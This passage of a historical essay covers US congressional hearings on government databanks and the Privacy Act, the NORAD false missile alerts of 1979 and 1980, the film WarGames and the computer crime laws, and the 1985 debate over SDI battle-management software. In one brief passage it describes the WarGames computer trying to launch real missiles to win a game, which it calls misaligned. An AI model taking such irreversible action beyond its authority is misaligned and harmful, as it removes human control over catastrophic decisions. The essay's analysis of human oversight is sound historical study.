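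The House Committee on Government Operations published its report on the proposal in 1968. The report advised against a centre until engineers had fully explored how to protect automated files, and called for an independent commission to supervise any future one. It thus reflected the technical witnesses' doubts about protection. Gallagher's subcommittee also recommended that a centre keep data only in aggregate form. That would have protected people better, but, as Baran had explained to Horton, nobody could use the totals to answer a new question. The recommendations applied only to a centre, so agencies were free to go on exchanging tapes. Kraus notes that Look magazine made a related point the same year: agencies matching one another's records already had a data centre in practice.

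The Senate Subcommittee on Administrative Practice and Procedure, led by Edward Long of Missouri, held two days of hearings on the proposal in March 1967, published as *Computer Privacy* (1967), and another in February 1968. It had also asked agencies what records they kept about individuals. They reported more than 3 billion, nearly half of which a computer could retrieve. These included 264.5 million criminal histories in a country of about 200 million people, so many of the records must have overlapped. Paul Armer, the RAND specialist who had advised the automation commission, discussed privacy outside government in his testimony to the subcommittee, *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (1968). If people paid by computer, banks and shops would know where they had been and what they had bought.

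### Ervin and the Army's files

Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat who chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, held eleven days of hearings on federal databanks in February and March 1971. A magazine article had revealed that the Army was using computers to keep files on civilians. Former Army intelligence agents testified that the operation had spread to virtually every group and person engaged in political protest, however lawful. Robert Froehlke, an assistant secretary of defence, said the Army had been responding to riots and violent protests but conceded that its decisions had been "inappropriate" and reported new regulations to limit the practice.

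The Army did this without a national data centre. Its own authorised staff collected the information with equipment that worked as intended, and no clear law prevented them. The case supports Baran's point about missing rules more than his point about connections, because one organisation had gathered its files deliberately. Arthur Miller, a law professor, told the senators that "1984 is a state of mind." He argued that such files do harm even if nobody uses them, because people who think the government is watching will hesitate to speak.

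Ervin's staff spent four years trying to find out what other databanks existed. They had learned of some only by luck. For example, a Secret Service request for information on people who made embarrassing remarks about officials reached them in an unmarked envelope. The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights published the results in a committee print, *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974), which counts 858 databanks in 54 agencies, with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. This count was a minimum because some agencies had answered evasively or not at all. The committee print recommended that the law require agencies to disclose every databank, tell people about their records and let them make corrections. It also recommended limits on exchanges between agencies, which had been Baran's subject in 1966.

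### From a code of practice to the Privacy Act

One of Ervin's witnesses in 1971 was Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who hoped that a computer could work as "a giant combination safe". The following year Richardson's department set up an advisory committee on automated personal data, and Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, chaired it. Its report of 1973, which Ware (1973) discusses in a paper also called *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles:

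- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct their records.
- An organisation that keeps or shares records must make sure they are reliable enough for the purpose and take precautions against misuse.

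None of these principles depends on the size or location of the computer. A study by Alan Westin and Michael Baker for the National Academy of Sciences (1972) also supported regulating conduct instead of equipment. Based on visits to 55 organisations, it found that those that had moved to computers mostly collected and shared information as they had before, and that the most sensitive facts were still on paper. It also found that networks for exchanging records were growing, and called for legal limits on sharing. The report is part of the record of *Privacy* (1974), three days of joint US Senate hearings held that June.

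Ervin had introduced a bill in May, and President Ford signed the Privacy Act on 31 December 1974. The Act requires federal agencies to publish notice of their record systems and gives people a right, with exceptions, to see and correct their own records. Agencies must protect the files and record most disclosures to outsiders, much as Baran had wanted systems to log the source of each request. In response to the Army hearings, the Act also forbids agencies to record how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech and protest, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record is part of authorised law enforcement.

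This passes the test of law, and the evidence that testimony contributed goes beyond timing. The Act's main rights closely follow the advisory committee's principles, and the senator who had heard the witnesses wrote the bill. But members had introduced 342 privacy bills between 1965 and 1972, many of them duplicates, and Ervin's subcommittee counted only two major laws that resulted. In August 1974 President Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal, which had shown the White House using federal power against its opponents. Much of the Act's content probably came from testimony, but many members probably voted for it because of Watergate.

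### Why the experts succeeded, and what the Act left out

The technical witnesses had several advantages. The data centre was an early proposal whose supporters had not settled its contents or safeguards, but it was concrete enough for members to ask what it would hold and who could see it. Members already knew about the harm because their constituents had complained about credit reports, lie detectors and personality tests. By 1973 there were also principles that a lawyer could turn into clauses without understanding how a computer worked.

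Baran was also advising caution to people who were already suspicious. Ruggles and Dunn knew federal statistics far better than anyone on the subcommittee, but they persuaded almost nobody. The episode is stronger evidence that experts can sharpen a fear Congress already has than that they can correct its mistakes.

The Act's largest omission was private business. Ware's committee had wanted its code to cover company databanks, and Ervin's first draft had covered them. Congress confined the Act almost entirely to federal agencies and left private records to a study commission, which could recommend rules but not enforce them. Credit bureaus were an exception, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already let people learn what was in their files and dispute it.

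The Act also did little to limit the linking of records between agencies. An agency could disclose a record without consent for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which it had collected the information, and agencies interpreted this broadly. In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began comparing lists of welfare recipients with the federal payroll to find improper claims. Congress passed specific rules for such computer matching only in 1988, twenty-two years after Baran had asked for ground rules in advance. Those rules cover only certain kinds of matching. They did not stop police forces from running facial recognition on driver's-licence photographs, a practice members of Congress objected to at hearings decades later. Federal agencies can also buy personal data from commercial brokers, which the Privacy Act does not regulate.

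## 1979 to 1984: false missile warnings and the film WarGames

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, American command posts received false computer warnings of a Soviet missile attack. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Barry Goldwater, to investigate. They relied on briefings and visits to military headquarters instead of hearings, and the committee published their findings as a committee print, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The two senators had to ask who could stop a military machine that reacted to a false signal, which the automation hearings had not addressed.

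### How the warning system worked

Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch. Ground radars then detected the missile itself, within minutes if a submarine had fired it near the coast and several minutes later if it came from the Soviet Union. The system used both kinds of sensor because a burst of heat that caused a false satellite warning should not appear on radar. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine's missile could arrive sooner and might destroy the radars and command posts, so officers had to assume that the whole system would keep working for only a short time.

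Four command posts watched the results. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, had its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, had one in Nebraska. The other two were in the Pentagon and at a reserve site in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four. All other sensors sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the results. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays for submarine-launched missiles, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD.

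If the data were threatening or merely ambiguous, the posts held a conference, which could rise through three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, and 147 on possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior people as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
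| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None, then or at any earlier time |

Officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. Officers also conferred whenever someone moved or adjusted a sensor. NORAD's spokesmen thought a computer or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of this before June 1980.

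Problems in NORAD's own equipment caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, though such errors were very rare compared with the 3,703 routine conferences. Real objects in flight caused the other two. In October 1979, a falling rocket body looked like a missile on a radar in Oregon. In March 1980, one of four missiles that the Soviet Union fired in a training exercise seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

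### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated one, and the system sent the simulated attack data across the command network. Ten interceptors took off from three bases in the United States and Canada. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that officers dismissed the alarm after six minutes, when satellites had not confirmed an attack. Radar sites also reported seeing no missiles, and relations with the Soviet Union were calm enough that officers doubted the warning from the start.

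The simulated attack was designed to look realistic, so the officers could not dismiss it as implausible. They needed sensor data to establish that it was false. NORAD had been testing on the computers it used for real warnings because it had no others. It later built a separate test centre for $16 million. This case contradicts the programmed-obedience view in an unusual way, because the testing introduced an error instead of removing one.

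Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained that false missile alerts were not rare and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

### The faulty circuit of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent a line-check message to the other posts to confirm that its lines to them were open. The message had the same format as a real attack message, but with zeros in place of the number of missiles launched.

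A circuit failed in the device that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages and began replacing zeros with 2s at random. If the field for submarine missiles read 000, changing the last digit would make it show two missiles, and changing the first digit as well would make it show 202. The fault also varied which post received the false numbers, so SAC might see an attack while the Pentagon saw none. NORAD saw nothing wrong because it had no display of its outgoing messages.

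At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller at SAC still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because standing instructions required this at any indication of an attack. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed missiles from submarines. Near Washington, the national emergency command plane taxied into position for take-off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

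By this time all four posts were convinced that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But such a conference triggered protective steps, so the Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC and the Pentagon again received false warnings of missiles, and bomber crews again started their engines. A White House memorandum of the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers handled this alert without a threat assessment conference. Another false alert in May or June 1980 remained unknown to the public until the National Security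 Archive obtained a memorandum that mentions it. Its details are still classified.

Contractors and Air Force engineers traced the June alerts to a single chip. Four teams checked whether tarnish on its pins had caused the fault and concluded that it had not. Hart and Goldwater describe four main repairs:

- NORAD added programs that follow each message through its preparation and confirm that the outgoing version matches the original data.
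- NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts.
- NORAD changed the line-check message so that it reported only the condition of the line. If a message with missile numbers went out, an alarm would now sound at NORAD.
- SAC told its duty officer to compare the sensors' direct data with NORAD's data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

The new instruction to SAC's duty officer changed the human check. On 3 June, the controller was following a rule to raise the alert before evaluating the warning. Hart and Goldwater defended the early alert as prudent, because bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape and crews who start their engines are still many steps away from an attack.

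### The senators' verdict and the auditors' findings

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The electronic part of the system had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". The officers had three reasons to reject the data: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays differed between posts. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had already given President Carter a similar assurance. In a memorandum that Time later quoted, Brown expected misleading indications to recur occasionally but saw no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable action based on them.

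The senators were less confident that the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided the data were false. They also wondered whether any checklist could cover every situation, and warned that false alerts would happen again.

The senators' other complaints were about management. Three Air Force commands shared responsibility for running and maintaining the warning system, and a fourth developed its equipment. NORAD also had to buy its computers under the same rules as the military's payroll offices, so an upgrade typically took five to seven years. The senators wanted one commander to manage the system and an exemption from the usual purchasing rules.

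The purchasing rules came from the Brooks Act of 1965, named after Jack Brooks of Texas, who now chaired the House Committee on Government Operations. The senators had blamed the rules only for delay and obsolete equipment, but Brooks thought they had blamed the rules for the false alerts. He asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate.

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO attributed the June alerts to inadequate software checks on outgoing messages, and the November alert to faulty procedures. It found no link between the failures and the purchasing rules, but it did find deeper problems with the computers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had required NORAD in 1970 to use a standard military model, despite NORAD's objections. The standard software could not easily handle warnings as they arrived, and NORAD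 had to postpone 49 of its requirements because the machines lacked capacity. Eight contractors worked on the system under four contracting offices, only one of them at NORAD.

GAO did its work for a chairman who wanted his law cleared of blame, but its figures support its conclusion. A typical upgrade took 64 months, including 34 for the purchase. NORAD's purchase also took 34 months, but its whole project was expected to take 155, so nearly all the delay came after the purchase. GAO also considered the false alerts more serious than the senators had, writing that they "nearly caused an international crisis". In testimony summarised in *Missile System Review* (1981), GAO told Brooks's subcommittee that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of the major false alerts.

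The next day the subcommittee heard from Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, who had been there for about two and a half months. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981) records the session. DeLauer brought a copy of the circuit board with the failed chip marked. "It was a failure of a chip," he said, though he conceded that there had been human error too. Frank Horton, who in 1966 had asked the engineer Paul Baran about a foolproof computer, asked whether DeLauer would respond to GAO's criticisms. DeLauer agreed that NORAD had been directed to buy the standard computers.

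Brooks then complained that the Pentagon needed 135 signatures "to buy a widget". DeLauer called the study behind this figure a good one. In a written answer for the record, the Pentagon corrected the number to 168 and added that it came from a single case that might not be typical. The exchange did not address GAO's more important point, that the chip had caused an alert only because nobody had designed the system to catch a false outgoing message.

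Four years later, Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told the same subcommittee that the chip had cost 46 cents. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, said that in the earlier incidents American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". NORAD had dealt with the known causes, but false events continued. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987 and now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. The committee had recommended quarterly progress reports to Congress, which a Pentagon witness had called "a little much for us to do". GAO found no evidence that anyone was sending the reports. According to GAO's *Modernization Costs for NORAD's Computers Understated*, the replacement was still unfinished in September 1990 and would cost at least $360 million more than Congress had been told.

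### What the alerts show about the human check

The officers caught the errors. By the Pentagon's account, they recognised the false data of June 1980 within two or three minutes, and no one called the president into a missile attack conference. A machine that launched missiles automatically in response to NORAD's messages could have started a war. The false alerts are therefore good evidence for keeping a person in the launch decision, which Congress eventually tried to require by law.

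These incidents are much weaker evidence that a person is a sufficient safeguard. Unlike the caseworkers at the invented benefits agency, SAC's officers could check the computer's warnings against data that had not passed through NORAD. They also had a few minutes to spare, there was no international crisis that made an attack seem likely, and the error in June looked like nonsense. The simulated attack of November 1979 did not, which may be partly why it took six minutes to dismiss.

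Some of these advantages were fragile. Bowsher reported in 1985 that NORAD and the other three posts did not process data identically, so they might assess the same information differently. In June 1980, disagreement between the posts had been a sign that the data were false, but officers could no longer rely on it if the posts could also disagree about a real attack.

A clean record over eighteen months is also weak evidence against rare mistakes. If officers wrongly believed one false alarm in every hundred, they would have about a 23 per cent chance of handling 147 without an error. They could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack because so many earlier warnings had been false. The senators had a similar worry.

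Hart and Goldwater's recommendations were more cautious than their verdict. They wanted the commander who decided whether the country was under attack to remain separate from the commander who would respond, and they welcomed repairs that gave officers better information. Procedure did change in line with the evidence, but mainly because of the false alerts, since NORAD and SAC had made the main repairs before the senators reported.

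### WarGames reaches Washington

The film *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, exactly three years after the first of the June alerts. A teenager looking for computer games dials into a NORAD computer and starts what he takes to be a game of nuclear war. The Air Force has put this computer in charge of its missiles after a test in which some crews failed to fire. The computer fills the command post's screens with simulated Soviet missiles, then tries to launch real American ones to win the game.

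The film contains two different dangers. The boy is an outsider who gets past weak security, while the computer has too much authority and cannot tell a game from a war. The computer has no malice and is only pursuing the goal its designers gave it, so researchers today might call it misaligned. The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 resembled the second danger much more than the first, since none of those with a publicly known cause involved an intruder.

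The screenwriters also cared about the second danger. In MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, the writer Lawrence Lasker describes meeting General James Hartinger, the commander of NORAD. As Lasker remembers it, Hartinger liked the message about keeping humans in the loop and complained that the Defense Department always wanted to take them out to move faster. Hartinger mentioned the false alarms and said, "I sleep well at night knowing that I'm in charge."

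Willis Ware, the RAND computer scientist who had chaired the 1973 privacy committee, also advised the writers. He told them that a hacker could plausibly reach NORAD, because officials who wanted to work from home on weekends sometimes left a telephone connection open.

President Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June. Four days later, at a meeting with officials and members of Congress, he described the plot and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs if something like that could really happen. The chairman came back a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think." The chairman had asked his staff whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers, not how much authority those computers should have. That question led to a secret directive on the security of government computers and communications, which Reagan signed in September 1984.

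### The hearings of autumn 1983

That summer the press also reported on the 414s, a group of young hackers named after Milwaukee's telephone area code. They had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a New York cancer hospital and elsewhere. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology, under Dan Glickman of Kansas, held hearings on computer security on 26 September and on 17 and 24 October.

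The subcommittee showed a clip from *WarGames*. Its report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984), says the clip illustrated how relatively easy it was for an unauthorised user to get into a computer. The report does not mention the film's other subject, a computer that controls nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Goodfellow, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI who testified on the first day, counted at least sixteen video cameras in a room packed with reporters.

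The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. Patrick said that manufacturers supplied computers with standard passwords printed in the manuals, and that many owners never changed them. The hackers had got into Los Alamos's computer system this way and created an account called "Joshua", after the password in the film. In answer to Bill Nelson of Florida, Patrick said he had first questioned whether this was right "once the FBI knocked at my door".

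Patrick's evidence suggested that the intrusions owed more to careless management than to technical brilliance. Goodfellow (1983), in *Telecommunications Security and Privacy*, agreed, describing a computer that the 414s had reportedly entered with the username "test" and the password "test". Goodfellow had broken into computers as a boy, and the company that caught him had hired him. He advised organisations to befriend curious hackers, but also wanted explicit criminal laws. Donn Parker, a colleague at SRI, called for such laws in almost the same words, so theirs should not count as two independent opinions.

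William Carney of New York, the subcommittee's senior Republican, took up the point about carelessness. He suggested that common sense among users might do more than a mass of new rules, and that raising public awareness might be the most useful thing the government could do. This fairly restated what Patrick and Goodfellow had said, but Carney still described the risk to people's financial records as hackers getting hold of them.

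Ware testified on the last day that the technical threat to commercial systems was minimal for the time being and that "the big threat is people within the system themselves." He cited Parker's collection of computer crimes, most of them committed by people who were authorised to use the system and knew how to exploit it. Defence systems faced a greater technical threat because a foreign power could spend heavily on attacks, but the military also investigated its staff before trusting them, while few companies did much vetting.

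The witnesses persuaded the subcommittee to adopt this view, even though attention to outside threats had filled the room with cameras. The subcommittee's report says that although the media concentrated on hackers and other intruders, the greatest threat remained "personnel who are authorized to access them". This correction passes the test of the report more clearly than any other in these years.

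The finding rested on good expert judgement, but nobody had measured the threat. Parker told the members that no valid statistics on computer crime existed. His files held 1,100 cases, most of them discovered by accident, and he wondered how many clever offenders had never been caught. The files would not include outsiders who left no trace or employees whose companies kept their thefts quiet. The subcommittee acknowledged the problem and asked for uniform reporting of computer crimes.

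Parker's list of the largest cases also included an airliner crash that killed 257 people, which he attributed to negligent programming of a navigation computer. Like the false missile warnings, the crash involved no intruder or thief. The subcommittee's personnel recommendations dealt mainly with abuse, through security clearances, training and warnings about penalties. They would have done little to prevent an honest mistake by a trusted programmer.

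### The computer crime laws of 1984 and 1986

Glickman asked the FBI whether it was a crime merely to enter someone else's computer on purpose. Floyd Clarke, an assistant director, replied that this would not in itself be a federal crime if the intruder did no damage and took no information. Members had found a real gap in the law on intrusions by outsiders. *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos, counts six computer crime bills introduced in the House in 1983.

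Congress passed the first federal computer crime law in October 1984, six months after the subcommittee's report. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the legislation watched clips from *WarGames* and treated it as a realistic picture of the threat. The law nevertheless covered some insiders. It applied to people who entered a computer without authorisation and to people who used authorised access for a purpose the authorisation did not cover. In either case, the person committed an offence only if they obtained classified information or certain financial records, or interfered with a government computer or its data.

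The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added new offences, including computer fraud, but was more lenient towards insiders in several respects. The offence of damaging data applied only to people with no authorisation to use the computer, and the offence of trespassing in a government computer no longer covered employees who used their own department's machines. The Act replaced the wording about purpose with the phrase "exceeds authorized access", meaning to obtain or alter information without being entitled to do so.

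That wording had a large effect decades later, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database. The 1984 report had identified people like him as the greatest threat, but the Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act because he was entitled to use the database, even though he had misused it.

Members of Congress may have remembered the finding and still had good reason not to make every employee who misused an office computer a federal criminal. An employer can dismiss an insider, but not an outsider. Criminal law also acts mostly after the harm is done. GAO had testified at the 1983 hearings that action by the agencies themselves would have the most tangible and timely effect, particularly if they checked their internal controls properly.

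The finding had more influence on a different law. Brooks objected to Reagan's 1984 directive because it gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a leading role in protecting domestic computers. Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Glickman introduced. The Act left the security of most unclassified federal systems to a civilian agency. It also required federal agencies to write security plans for their sensitive computers and to train the employees who managed or used them, much as Glickman's subcommittee had recommended in 1984. The recommendation therefore passes the test of law, though it took three years. The Act did not cover private companies, where Ware had seen the least effort to check on trusted employees.

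## 1983 to 1988: missile defence software and the race with Japan

In March 1983, ten weeks before *WarGames* opened, President Reagan asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, studied ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. NORAD's computers, which had produced the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, only warned officers about missiles, but the computers of a missile defence would also have to aim and fire weapons in a battle that might last half an hour.

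### What the computers had to do

An intercontinental missile's motors burn for a few minutes. The missile then releases a "bus", which sends about ten warheads along slightly different paths and may release decoys as well. The warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to hit a warhead comes as it re-enters the atmosphere, and may last only 40 seconds. These times come from the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. The group was a panel of computer specialists advising the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge of the programme.

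The best time to hit a missile is while its motors are burning, because one hit then destroys all its warheads. Only weapons in orbit could do this, and satellites keep moving. The panel assumed that a space weapon would have a range of about 2,000 kilometres, so each armed satellite would cover about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. Out of 400 satellites, only about ten could fire at missiles launched from a single place. Computers would have to work out which ten and divide the missiles among them within minutes.

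*A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a thesis by Adams, an Air Force captain, says the defence might have to deal with thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. Its computers would have to track each object, tell warheads from decoys, choose a weapon for each target and check whether the shot had hit. Engineers called the program coordinating this work "battle-management software". In 1983, a Pentagon study under James Fletcher estimated that the program would need 10 million lines of instructions, and some later estimates exceeded 40 million. These were rough guesses, since nobody yet knew which sensors and weapons the program would control.

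### Parnas's case against the software

SDIO asked nine experts to advise it on battle management for $1,000 a day, including David Parnas, a professor of computer science in British Columbia. Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985, after attending the panel's first meeting, and sent eight short essays with his letter of resignation. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that he had helped develop software for a Navy fighter-bomber and did not object to weapons in general.

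*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If the load on a bridge increases slightly, the bridge bends slightly more, so engineers who test it at several loads can trust it at the loads in between. A program moves between separate states, and changing one digit can send it down a completely different path. A successful test is therefore little evidence about untested cases. Computer hardware also has a huge number of states, but engineers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit completely. Programs rarely have this repetitive structure.

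Even a simple program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress by its expert agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of a calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. If either number can be negative, there are about 40 million billion possible sums, and testing one every second would take about 1.3 billion years. Testing a million every second would still take about 1,300 years.

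A program that aims weapons also depends on assumptions about its targets, and the Soviet Union could make these false by changing its missiles and decoys on the day of the battle. If the programmers expected decoys to cool faster than warheads, for example, the attacker could put a small heater in each decoy. The program could then follow its instructions perfectly and still waste its shots on decoys. Its specification, the description of what it should do, would be wrong, and the programmers would have no way of knowing this in advance.

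Military software normally becomes reliable through trial and repair. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to correct software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Even a small change to an aircraft's software required ground tests and then flights that closely imitated combat, and faults still appeared in battle. Programmers could not stage a nuclear attack to test missile defence software, or correct it during a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. After NORAD's false alert of 3 June 1980, engineers could run the equipment again until the fault recurred, but if a missile defence failed during an attack, there would probably be no chance to fix it and try again.

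Engineers can design software to keep working when some of its parts fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only when the designers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. In a nuclear attack, an enemy would destroy many parts at once, and a late answer would be useless.

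Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence to help either. In one popular method at the time, developers asked human experts how they solved a problem, wrote the answers into a program as rules, and added another rule whenever the program met a case it could not handle. Parnas trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones: "One never knows when the program will fail." There were also no experts to ask, because nobody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Modern AI can learn from data without an expert's rules, but it would still need realistic examples of Soviet decoys, which the Soviet Union had strong reason to keep secret.

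Mathematical proof was another possible solution. The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were all well under 500 lines long, while SDI might need 10 million. This objection is weaker now, because computers can check far longer proofs. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification is based on the assumption that decoys cool quickly, a program can meet it and still shoot at heated decoys.

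Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." The software might have worked, but nobody could have known beforehand. His argument contradicts the programmed-obedience view, because the software could have failed even with a good operator and no bug that testing could have removed.

### Three replies

Commander James Offutt, the SDIO official who received the resignation letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. But SDI was a research programme, and Offutt was convinced that computer simulations could provide realistic tests.

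The panel that Parnas had left became known as the Eastport Study Group. It met for 17 days under Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California and reported in December 1985. It concluded that technology available within several years could produce the software, provided that SDIO changed the design of the whole system. Contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, at less than 5 per cent of the total cost. Several had also adopted the Fletcher study's idea of a shared central file of every object in the sky, which would make all parts of the defence depend on each other.

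The panel preferred a looser design, in which groups of satellites would fight largely on their own. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. The looser design would also be easier to test. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of those missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The panel hoped to judge a defence in the same way, by testing small parts of it.

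This reply answers Parnas's argument about size better than the argument about the unknown enemy. Suppose there are 100 satellite groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about five groups will fail, and the chance that 90 fail together is practically zero. But if all the groups run the same program, a new kind of decoy that defeats one could defeat them all, so there may be a 5 per cent chance that all 100 fail at once. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also noted that the analysis behind the 20 per cent estimate was not available, and that groups exchanging a little tracking information would need nearly as complex a design as groups exchanging a lot.

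The panel accepted more of Parnas's case than its conclusion suggests. It wrote that software faced "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and that there could never be a full-scale test without a war.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected to the claim that the task was impossible. In July 1985 he drafted a statement, *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), apparently for Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson, both Republicans on the armed services committees. He argued that no law of computer science prevents anyone from verifying even the most complex program, and that engineers could simulate conditions harsher than a real war and prove parts of the program correct. He added that the Soviet Union would have trouble debugging its own countermeasures. A second draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985),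 accuses SDI's critics of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise to support a political cause. In *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), McCarthy recalled that he repeated the main objection at a press conference, but reporters showed little interest.

McCarthy was right that no such law exists. Parnas had argued mostly from experience, and experience can't prove that a future method will fail. But knowing that software could be verified in principle was of limited use to a president who had to decide whether to rely on one particular system. Even a harsh simulation includes only the enemy tactics its designers have thought of.

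McCarthy also pointed out that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter an attack. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and the defence stopped half of them, the remaining 5,000 could still destroy American cities. But Soviet planners could no longer be sure which missile silos and command posts their attack would destroy, so they might be less tempted to strike first. The Eastport Study Group expected early versions of the defence to have this kind of effect, not to be "near-perfect".

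Parnas (1986) replied in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that an untrustworthy defence would not allow the United States to give up deterrence, so it would not achieve Reagan's goal. The two sides were partly judging different projects, since Parnas took Reagan's speech literally, while SDIO told OTA that neither it nor the president had ever promised a leakproof shield. Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, also attacked the panel's report. Cohen and Seitz answered in *Star Wars Software* that the report dealt only with technical and management questions, and that proposing national policy was not their job.

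### The Senate hearing of December 1985

Warner's subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee held five days of hearings on SDI between 30 October and 5 December 1985. The transcript is the committee's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986). On 3 December the subcommittee heard Parnas and two witnesses who disagreed with him, Cohen and Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice-president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Cohen and Buchsbaum both sat on SDI panels that the Pentagon had organised.

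Parnas told the senators that the software would be vulnerable to "catastrophic failure" and that the country could not trust it. Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas applied this to decentralised designs as well, which answered Cohen's panel. Buchsbaum replied that some critics were demanding perfect software, although a large system could compensate for errors. The American telephone network did so every day and was more reliable than its individual parts. Cohen thought that programmers could write the software without any breakthrough, and that critics were concentrating on software because advances in sensors and other technology had weakened their earlier objections.

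Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's largest operating system, also said at the hearings that he saw no reason why programmers could not build SDI's software with existing technology. In a book on software projects, however, Brooks had advised managers to "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow", because the first version of a new kind of system is barely usable. OTA quoted both opinions. A missile defence could go through many versions in peacetime, but only a war would show whether the latest one worked.

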